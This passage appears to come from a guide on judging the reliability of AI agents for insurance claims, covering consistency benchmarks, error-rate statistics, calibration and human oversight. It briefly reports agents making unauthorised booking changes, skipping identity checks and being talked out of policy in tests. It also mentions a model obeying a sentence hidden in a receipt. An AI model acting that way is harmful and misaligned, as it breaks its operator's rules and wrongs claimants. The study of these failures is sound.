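Overall, they found that reliability had improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy had risen steadily. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, outcome consistency across the two sets of tasks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents, right 75–80% of the time, also have the four highest consistency scores. But the least accurate agent, right only 17% of the time, comes fifth with 0.80 because it fails so consistently.

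Individual models show the same slow progress on the airline tasks. The scores below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its equivalents for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The last column is calculated from them, with a correction because five runs make a system look more consistent than it is. For example, the erratic system above would score 0.71 on average in a five-run test, not 0.64.

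| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | about 15% |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | about 13% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | about 11% |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled from the oldest of these models to the newest, while disagreement between runs fell by only about four percentage points. If the insurer's model behaved like GPT-5.5 on these tasks, a second run would change the result of roughly 4,300 claims a year. Nobody knows whether it would, since travel claims may be easier or harder than airline bookings. The numbers are also rough because there are only 26 tasks, so a split between runs on one task can account for the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.83.

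None of the three models in the table is a reasoning model in Princeton's classification. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. On the airline tasks, they were not significantly more consistent. A committee therefore shouldn't assume that a model will treat like cases alike just because it reasons before answering.

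Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs diverge more. Consistency also varies with the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on the open-ended GAIA questions, though this score also counts how similar the steps and costs were. The difference favours the narrow scope that reviewers already tend to ask for.

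Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. On the dashboard, the mix of actions scores between 0.77 and 0.90 and their sequence between 0.58 and 0.78, where 1 means identical. An auditor who expects every file to show a policy check followed by a flight check will find many that don't, even among correct decisions.

#### Rewording and faults

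Princeton measures sensitivity to rewording by dividing a model's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. The results range from 0.76 to 0.96 across the 15 agents, so the most sensitive one lost about a quarter of its accuracy when only the wording changed. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, which implies a fall in accuracy from 60% to about 53%, while GPT-5.5 lost none.

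The measure compares totals rather than individual cases, so a model that newly fails three tasks and newly solves three others still gets a perfect score of 1. An insurer worried about equal treatment should count how many claims get a different result when someone rewrites them.

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tool calls failed at random. The researchers call it counterintuitive that models handle real technical faults better than changes in phrasing.

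#### Limits of the evidence

The group used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Outcome consistency measures only whether each run succeeded, so two runs that refund the wrong amount count as consistent even if one refunds €50 and the other €500. The researchers add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher setting some tasks need for best accuracy.

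AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which presented the February 2026 preprint in a newsletter, gives an older, lower range of 30% to 75%. The formula then gave a task zero whenever the five runs were not unanimous, so four successes out of five scored no higher than an even split. The group has since corrected the formula. It also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file on the test system and on public websites, and closed those routes.

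As of 25 November 2026, the dashboard still covered 15 agents, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and an insurer choosing a model now would probably pick one that the dashboard doesn't cover.

### Agents that operate a computer

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is wider when an agent operates software through the screen, as it might have to with an insurer's old claims system. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of everyday jobs in desktop programs and browsers. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs, so on roughly two tasks in five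 it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

The researchers tried to remove the causes one at a time, eliminating the randomness in choosing tokens for three smaller open models, and also the effect of batch size. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Without that randomness, all three models still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. The researchers suggest that a little randomness helps an agent adapt when something on the screen changes. Cosmetic changes to the screen alone lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61.2% to 55.7%.

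Clearer instructions helped more reliably. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, then compared how often each model succeeded in all three runs.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

They took the clarifications from the program that marks the answers. An insurer has no such program, but its own staff could clarify its policy. If the policy excludes "unattended" bags without defining the word, the model may count a bag beside a sleeping owner as unattended in one run and attended in the next. The insurer could write down how it wants handlers to read the clause and give the model the same text. This costs less than changing models and would help the handlers too.

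The researchers also had agents learn from earlier attempts by turning them into a plan for later runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude got worse at first and gained nothing overall. The researchers told the system which earlier attempts had succeeded, but a claims department gets that information late or never.

### Legal, financial and medical judgments

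Booking changes have a right answer that a program can check, but many consequential decisions require judgement. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked models which side should win in 500 questions drawn from real court cases, each with facts and arguments for two parties. At temperature zero, Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on about a tenth of the questions, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each did so on more than two-fifths. These were hard cases and the models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would handle a simple claim, such as one for a delayed bag. They are more relevant to disputed exclusions, which an insurer would least want decided by chance.

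Models are much more consistent on simpler judgments. Wang and Wang, in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (2025), ran three OpenAI models 50 times on finance and accounting tasks. The models were almost perfectly consistent when they sorted texts into two classes or rated their tone, and less consistent on more complex work such as prediction. More advanced models were not always more consistent. Combining three to five runs made the results much steadier, as the arithmetic of majority voting would suggest.

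The wording of a patient's message can bias a model's medical advice in one direction. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. Models became 7 to 9 per cent more likely to advise the patient to manage the problem at home. Repeating the same message would not reveal this bias, because a model could give a patient who sounds uncertain the same worse advice every time. A tester has to compare versions of the same case, as the insurer's validator would with a claim and a copy rewritten in poor English.

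No public test appears to have run current reasoning models repeatedly on the same real insurance claims or credit applications, so an insurer has to run that test on its own files.

### How consistent are people?

Staff often disagree with each other about the same case, which makes them a less demanding comparison for a model. Managers also underestimate this disagreement. *Noise* put the gap between two claims adjusters at 43%, but executives asked to guess it usually said about 10%.

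Decisions about people's lives vary as well. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, reports that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to 5%. The judges saw different applicants, but differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Controlled studies remove that doubt by giving professionals identical material. Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists examine breast biopsies. The pathologists agreed with an expert panel's diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a condition between harmless and cancerous. The researchers had deliberately included a larger share of difficult slides than a clinic would normally see.

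People also judge the same case differently on different occasions. Jackson and colleagues (2017) found that when some of the same pathologists re-examined the same slides at least nine months later, they repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested 72 fingerprint examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions that two prints did or did not match, and most who changed their minds switched to "inconclusive".

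The figure for fingerprints is close to GPT-5.5's on the airline tasks, where pairs of runs agreed about 89% of the time. The tasks are too different to show which is more consistent, but a committee that rejects a model because one claim in nine might be decided differently on a second run should first check how consistent its own claims handlers are. Wang and Wang found that models were more consistent than human experts on the tasks they studied.

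The insurer could run its own comparison by having two handlers independently decide the same 200 old claims and having the model decide each claim five times. At 15 minutes a claim, the handlers would need only about 100 hours between them. The relevant human figure is how often the two handlers disagree, since a claimant can't choose who handles her file.

### Equal treatment, audit and repeated errors

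Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times, approving it three times and denying it twice. If two customers in identical circumstances get different answers, the airline risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. It would also struggle to explain the difference, because neither customer did anything to cause it.

Inconsistency also weakens any explanation that relies on rerunning a claim with one fact changed. Suppose the model approves a claim when the insurer adds a missing receipt, but also approves it in three of ten reruns without the receipt. The insurer then cannot tell the claimant that she was refused because the receipt was missing. It would need to run each version many times, and even then it could honestly say only that the receipt would have raised her chances.

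The same problem affects internal audit. Rerunning a case doesn't show how the model reached its original decision, and a different answer doesn't mean that decision was wrong. Auditors therefore need the documents, instructions, model version, tool results and answer saved at the time of the decision.

A system can decide cases consistently and still be wrong. Suppose a clause affects 2% of the insurer's claims, or 800 a year. If one of five handlers misreads it, about 160 claimants suffer, and a colleague may notice that the decisions differ. If the model misreads it every time, all 800 suffer, and rerunning the claims won't reveal the error because the model's outcome consistency on them would be a perfect 1.

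Errors of this kind may be common. Renaud de la Gueronniere of Toloka reports in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (2026) that 18 models made stable errors on about 1,000 private business tasks, and that different models shared them. Toloka sells data and tests for AI, so it has an interest in the result, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. If the result is right, a second model from another supplier would often repeat the first one's mistake, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

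Shared errors are especially serious in lending. If a credit officer at one bank wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another bank. But if both banks use the same model, the second will probably reject her too.

Consistent errors are easier to correct. Once a claims handler discovers that the model has misread a clause, the insurer can search for every claim involving that clause and pay the people who were wrongly refused. An erratic model's mistakes may have nothing in common, so the insurer may have to review the files one by one.

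## What error rate can a test establish, and how low is low enough?

A model that decides 1,000 test claims without a serious mistake could still make about 120 a year on the travel insurer's 40,000 claims. Whether 120 is too many depends on what the mistakes are, whom they harm and how many the staff make now.

### Three kinds of error

The insurer's model can pay a claim it should have refused (a wrongful approval) or refuse one it should have paid (a wrongful refusal). It can also make a rare severe error, whose damage far exceeds the value of the claim, such as emailing one traveller's medical records to another.

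An accuracy figure counts wrongly approved and wrongly rejected claims together. Suppose that 36,000 of the year's 40,000 claims are valid, and that two models each decide 97% of the 40,000 correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims paid | 1,100 (27.5% of invalid claims) | 100 (2.5%) |
| Valid claims refused | 100 (0.3% of valid claims) | 1,100 (3.1%) |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |

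Model A would cost the insurer more money, while Model B would wrong eleven times as many travellers. A program that paid every claim without reading it would be 90% accurate. If either model also sent 20 people's medical records to strangers, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points, and only if the testers counted the leaks as errors.

A committee therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of error. In the eye-screening trial, the researchers set one target for missed disease and another for false alarms.

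### The rule of three

Suppose the model makes a serious error on a share p of claims, and the insurer tests it on n claims that are independent of each other and representative of future ones. The model gets through one claim without a serious error with probability 1 − p, and through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The insurer wants to know how high p could be without making a clean test very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

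(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

If a model makes no serious errors in 1,000 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.3%, or 120 serious errors in 40,000 claims. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the bound is 0.1%, or 40 errors. These figures are upper bounds rather than forecasts, and the true number may be zero. If the model's error rate were above the bound, it would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a serious error.

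The bound rises quickly once the model makes a mistake. The table gives the number of serious errors a year that the insurer could not rule out.

| Serious errors found in the test | After 1,000 tests | After 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 40 |
| 1 | 190 | 63 |
| 3 | 310 | 103 |

The project team can't return to the first row by correcting the instructions and running the same files again. Once the team has adjusted the system to those files, success on them is weak evidence that it will handle new ones correctly, so the validator needs a fresh set.

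The rule also applies to each group of claimants separately. If only 60 of the 1,000 test claims are in Polish, the error rate on Polish claims could still be as high as about 5% even if the model gets all 60 right. The validator can lower this bound by including more claims from small groups. The same approach works for invalid claims. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 of them, and if the model refused all 100, it might still pay up to 3% of invalid claims, or 120 a year. With 1,000 invalid claims in the test, the bound would fall to about 12 a year. Finding 1,000 claims known to be invalid is difficult, however, because the most skilful frauds go unnoticed.

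The Financial Stability Board wants firms to match the amount of testing to a system's importance and risk. It sets no number of tests, so the committee has to decide what error rate it could accept and calculate the number from that. To rule out more than four serious errors a year, the insurer would need 30,000 tests without a serious error. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, so engineers also have to analyse how each part can fail and add backups.

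### What breaks the bound

The rule of three assumes that the test files resemble future claims. A thousand claims from July and August contain few skiing injuries. Old files are also a poor guide to fraud, because once the system is live, fraudsters can find out which forged receipts it accepts and send more of them.

The test also needs correct answers to mark against. Rabanser and colleagues left out airline tasks with faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. On the remaining 26 tasks, every agent was more accurate, and most agents' confidence matched their results better. A model that solves a task correctly and confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. If 1% of the insurer's answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about ten tests in 1,000, and a model that passes all 1,000 must have given the same wrong answer as the key about ten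 times. The test can't establish an error rate much below that of its own answer key. If two experienced handlers still disagree about a file after discussing it, the validator should report it separately instead of forcing an answer.

After a model update or a change in the policy wording, an insurer has to start counting clean tests again from zero. Checking 3,000 new files at 15 minutes each takes 750 hours, almost a month's work for the five people who could decide all the claims by hand. An insurer whose supplier updates the model every month can't spend that long testing each version, so it will have to run a smaller test and accept a weaker bound on the error rate, or negotiate for a version that stays fixed.

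Finally, test claims are often not independent. Suppose the 1,000 files come from 20 cancelled flights, with 50 passengers claiming for each. If the model gets all 50 claims for a flight right or all 50 wrong, because they all depend on how it interprets the same cancellation, the insurer has effectively run 20 tests. The upper bound is then about 14% instead of 0.3%. Running 200 claims five times each doesn't amount to 1,000 tests either. The reruns measure how much the model's decisions vary on the same claim but add little information about claims it hasn't seen.

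### The approval sum

A committee can compare the savings from automation with the cost of additional mistakes. For each decision:

net benefit = s − (a × A + r × R) − c

Here s is the saving in handling costs and c is the cost of oversight. The model's rate of wrongful approvals exceeds the staff's by a, and each wrongful approval costs A. Its rate of wrongful refusals exceeds theirs by r, and each wrongful refusal costs R. If the model has a lower rate of either error than the staff, the corresponding a or r is negative and adds to the benefit.

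The insurer might assume that:

- a handler costs €10 a claim (15 minutes at €40 an hour) and the model costs €0.50,
- testing and monitoring the model costs €100,000 a year, or €2.50 a claim,
- a wrongful payment costs €400, and a wrongful refusal costs €1,000 once the claimant's borrowing, lost time and distress are included, and
- handlers wrongly pay 2% of claims and wrongly refuse 1%, while the model does each 2% of the time.

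The net benefit of letting the model decide every claim is then 9.50 − (0 × 400 + 0.01 × 1,000) − 2.50, a loss of €3 a claim, or €120,000 a year. The result changes if the model pays three-quarters of the claims and passes the rest to handlers, and the error rates stay at the handlers' current levels.

| Cost per claim | Handlers decide | Model decides everything | Model pays 75%, handlers decide the rest |
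|---|---|---|---|
| Handling | €10.00 | €0.50 | €3.00 |
| Oversight of the model | – | €2.50 | €2.50 |
| Wrongful payments | €8.00 | €8.00 | €8.00 |
| Wrongful refusals | €10.00 | €20.00 | €10.00 |
| Total | €28.00 | €31.00 | €23.50 |

The mixed arrangement saves €4.50 a claim, or €180,000 a year. The claims left for the handlers will probably be harder than average, but the arrangement still saves money if those claims take less than about 42 minutes each.

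These results depend heavily on the cost the committee assigns to a wrongful refusal. If it counts only the €400 that the claimant didn't receive, letting the model decide everything saves €3 a claim instead of losing €3. The break-even cost is €700. An insurer that counted only its own cash would record a gain of €400 from every wrongly refused claimant who gave up. The claims department shouldn't choose this figure, because it benefits from a low one.

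The error rates are uncertain too. With the €1,000 figure, the model breaks even if it wrongly refuses 1.7% of claims. If the validator finds 20 wrongful refusals in 1,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the insurer doesn't know whether the model would save or lose money. A cautious committee would use the upper end of that range in its calculation.

#### A separate cap on severe harm

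Under this calculation, enough savings can justify any harm. If the model exposed four people's medical records each year and the insurer counted each leak as a €20,000 loss, the average cost of a claim would rise by only €2, and the mixed arrangement would still save €2.50 per claim. A board may reasonably find four leaks a year unacceptable anyway, and it can set a limit that no saving can override.

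Rabanser and colleagues take a similar view. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint that any decline violates, because an average can hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their separate safety score, which multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, can still hide rare but serious violations. It weights a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, so an agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks scores the same as an agent with one high-severity violation.

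Testing alone usually can't show that a system stays below a strict cap. To rule out more than one leak a year, the insurer would need 120,000 tests without a leak, three times its annual volume. Making the error impossible, or nearly so, is more practical. If the model has no means of sending documents, it can't email a medical file to the wrong traveller.

### Deciding only the confident cases

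The insurer can use selective automation, in which the system decides only the claims where its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to a person.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in 1970. Suppose the model is right with probability q, a wrong decision costs L, and a person can settle the case correctly for h. The model should decide when (1 − q) × L is less than h, or q is greater than 1 − h/L. If a handler's time costs €10 per case, a wrong payment costs €400 and a wrong refusal costs €1,000, the insurer should let the model pay a claim if q is above 97.5% and refuse one only if q is above 99%. Since handlers also make mistakes, the true thresholds are somewhat lower, but a refusal still needs more confidence than a payment.

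This rule works only if the model's confidence scores have good calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the model is right. If it assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 1,000 claims, about 900 of those answers should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 90% to every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the insurer decide which claims to pass on. A model that assigns 80% to all its right answers and 70% to all its wrong ones is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, so the insurer could catch every error by setting the threshold at 75%.

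Suppose the model gets 2,000 of the 40,000 claims wrong, and the insurer sends the 8,000 least confident cases to handlers. If those cases include 1,600 of the errors, the model makes only 400 errors on the other 32,000 claims, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. But if the model's confidence scores are unrelated to whether it is right, the 8,000 cases are in effect a random sample. They contain only 400 of the errors, and the model's error rate on the remaining claims stays at 5%.

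#### Do the models know when they are wrong?

In the Princeton tests, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were generally the best calibrated. But all the agents were still severely overconfident on the airline tasks, and only the newer Claude models did modestly better. Agents were better calibrated on GAIA, which consists of open-ended research questions, though Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently too cautious there.

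Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. They also checked whether agents could raise their accuracy by skipping the tasks they were least sure of. Most could to some extent on GAIA, but on the airline tasks only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than skipping tasks at random, and only modestly. These comparisons are rough because there were just 26 airline tasks. But those tasks resemble claims handling more closely than GAIA does, so the insurer shouldn't rely on a model's own confidence score until it has tested the score on its own files.

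The researchers chose self-assessment because companies that sell access to leading models generally don't expose the models' internal probabilities. They mention other methods, including asking a second model to judge the work and training a separate program to predict failures. Training such a program requires examples with known outcomes, which most users lack but an insurer with years of decided claims may have. The insurer could also use facts about the claim, such as a missing receipt or a diagnosis, to choose which cases go to a handler. The size of the claim is another useful fact, because a skilled forger can't hide it even if his perfect paperwork makes the model confident.

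### How often do current models go wrong?

Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in the airline tests. Rabanser and colleagues also checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, skipped identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of its policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. An older model, GPT-4o, judged the transcripts, so the counts include some of its errors. Its instructions named refunds that were too large but not those that were too small, although a general instruction to check for correct amounts may have covered them. This omission matters for the insurer because underpayment is the error that hurts claimants.

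The researchers attribute the wrong amounts to the difficulty of doing exact arithmetic during a conversation. This is another reason to use the model only to extract the figures and have ordinary software do the calculation.

Recent results for professional work come mostly from the companies that sell the models. In finance, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. The questions require the model to pick the right figures out of real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The error rate for a single attempt must lie between 7.5%, if the model failed each of the remaining questions only once in five attempts, and 37.5%, if it failed them every time.

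OpenAI says that Astra passed more than twice as many assignments as Claude Fable 5.2 on a test by the legal software company Harvey. An invented citation or other material factual error means a score of zero, which is a sensible way to mark legal work. But the claim doesn't include either model's pass rate, so Astra could have passed 80% of the assignments or only 8%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports less favourable results from independent testing. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Astra and Fable 5.2, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

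The type of task can matter more than the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But the success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of a new model and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for customers. These are OpenAI's own estimates. Many of the failures were presumably obvious to the researcher who had assigned the task, whereas a claims department has to worry more about wrong decisions that look right.

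*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., Microsoft, 2025) compared AI directly with physicians, though under artificial conditions. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that is now well out of date, diagnosed about 79% of them correctly, while experienced physicians diagnosed 20%. The physicians were not allowed to consult search engines, reference books or colleagues, though doctors would normally do so for cases like these. The journal also selects cases because they are unusual, so neither figure predicts error rates in an ordinary clinic.

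None of these tests used insurance claims, so the insurer can't take an error rate from them for its approval calculation. But they are a good reason to doubt that any current model is almost always right.

### What happens when the work has to be more reliable?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)* introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model takes. To calculate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time people needed. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the model succeeding four times in five.

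METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report that tdo (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the length of task the model could handle by more than four-fifths.

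Neither level would be good enough for paying claims unchecked. METR uses a standard curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. Two points determine the curve, so it can be extended to stricter success requirements.

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
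| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last three rows extrapolate from METR's two figures and shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that across 228 tasks, those that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that took two minutes. In that range, a small change in the required success rate can move the horizon a long way. But the general pattern is sound, since a model that can do a task half the time can't necessarily do it reliably.

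Newer models have much longer horizons. The technology writer Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at an 80% success rate on METR's chart in early 2026. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could also make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

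Horizons are far shorter in real work. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, using data the companies have published about their internal use of AI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible assignments. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled contractors who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the project works faster. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark.

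METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

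METR's chart doesn't show that the model can handle travel claims, even though a claim takes a handler 15 minutes and the chart puts the model at four hours. The four hours is for software tasks that the model fails one time in five, and a 20% failure rate on the insurer's claims would mean 8,000 failures a year. Deciding whether a traveller took reasonable care of her bag is also closer to the judgement tasks than to the programming ones.

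### Is it enough to match human error rates?

People who propose an AI system often argue that it only has to be as good as the staff it replaces. This argument has some merit, because a committee doesn't protect anyone by rejecting a model that makes the same mistakes as those staff.

Two error rates can be equal even if one set of errors does more harm. Claims handlers and a model might each get 3% of claims wrong, with the handlers mostly paying too much and the model mostly refusing valid claims. The model might also occasionally make an error that no handler would make, such as paying a claim because a sentence hidden in the receipt instructed it to.

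A single model's errors are also more likely to occur together than those of several people. Five handlers who each wrongly refuse 1% of claims will together make about 400 of these mistakes a year, for many different reasons. A model with the same average might make almost none for two years and then 1,200 in the third, after an update changes how it reads a clause. Although the long-run rate is the same, the insurer needs enough money and staff to deal with the bad year, and a test before launch could easily miss the problem.

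The model also has to be compared with the whole system it would replace. At many insurers, a supervisor checks some of each handler's files, and colleagues notice odd decisions. If the model replaces these checks as well as the handler, it needs a lower error rate than a handler working alone. The Microsoft study didn't make this fuller comparison, since it tested o3 against doctors who had none of their usual help. The insurer should also compare the model with handlers who use it as an adviser. If those handlers get 1% of claims wrong, while the model alone and handlers alone each get 3% wrong, full automation would lead to three times as many errors as using the model as an adviser.

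The model doesn't always need to match the staff's error rate, either. In the approval sum, it could wrongly refuse up to 1.7% of claims, compared with the handlers' 1%, before its costs outweighed its savings. That would mean up to 280 more wrongly refused travellers a year, while the savings would go mainly to the insurer. The sum counts a euro lost by a claimant the same as a euro saved by the company, and a committee may reasonably disagree with that. It could require that no group of claimants is worse off than under the handlers, and use savings only to choose between systems that meet this condition.

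To apply any such standard, the insurer has to test the handlers and the model on the same files, and the same people have to mark both without knowing which decisions came from which. If each gets 20 out of 1,000 claims wrong, the model's true error rate could still be more than one percentage point higher than the handlers', which would mean more than 400 extra wrong decisions a year. To rule out a difference of that size, the insurer will need several thousand files.

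## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch only some of an AI system's mistakes, and they occasionally replace a correct decision with a wrong one. In experiments, even experienced professionals often follow wrong advice on cases they would have judged correctly alone. Review works better when the reviewer has information the system lacks, and the time and motive to use it.

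### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the travel insurer's model proposes refusing a €600 claim for a stolen camera on the grounds that the traveller left it unattended in a café, and a handler has to confirm the refusal. To catch a mistake, she needs information that the model lacked or misread. If she sees only the model's summary, which doesn't mention that the traveller's husband was sitting beside the camera, she will confirm the refusal however careful she is. She also needs time to read the traveller's letter, and she needs to know how the insurer interprets "unattended". After two years of only confirming proposals, she may have lost some of that knowledge.

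A claims handler needs the authority to pay the claim herself and a reason to use it. If the insurer measures her by files closed per hour, and she has to write a justification only when she disagrees with the model, disagreeing means extra work for no benefit. The Financial Stability Board says that overseers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggests performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions. A handler's review may meet the legal test of meaningful involvement even if she misses most of the model's mistakes.

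### Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can supervise algorithms, but that most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably.

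An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee sign every output without examining it. Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem if they use it badly. Green cites a study in which London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In his view, American judges often made the opposite mistake by overruling algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

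Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Officials feel safe adopting it, and can later blame the employee who approved its output. He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system.

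The demand for evidence applies to companies too. Committees that require a model's error rate before approving it often don't ask how many of its errors the reviewer catches. But Green's examples come largely from policing and criminal justice, where the reviewer can't look up the right answer. A judge who detains a defendant despite a low risk score may also be giving public safety more weight than the algorithm's designers did, rather than making a mistake. A claims handler can check the system's decision against the policy and the receipt, which makes its mistakes easier to catch.

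### How often do people follow wrong advice?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People act on incorrect advice (errors of commission), or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (errors of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), with 80 students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that the aid would have missed, while students with the aid responded to 59%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

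Experts can also be misled by a system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

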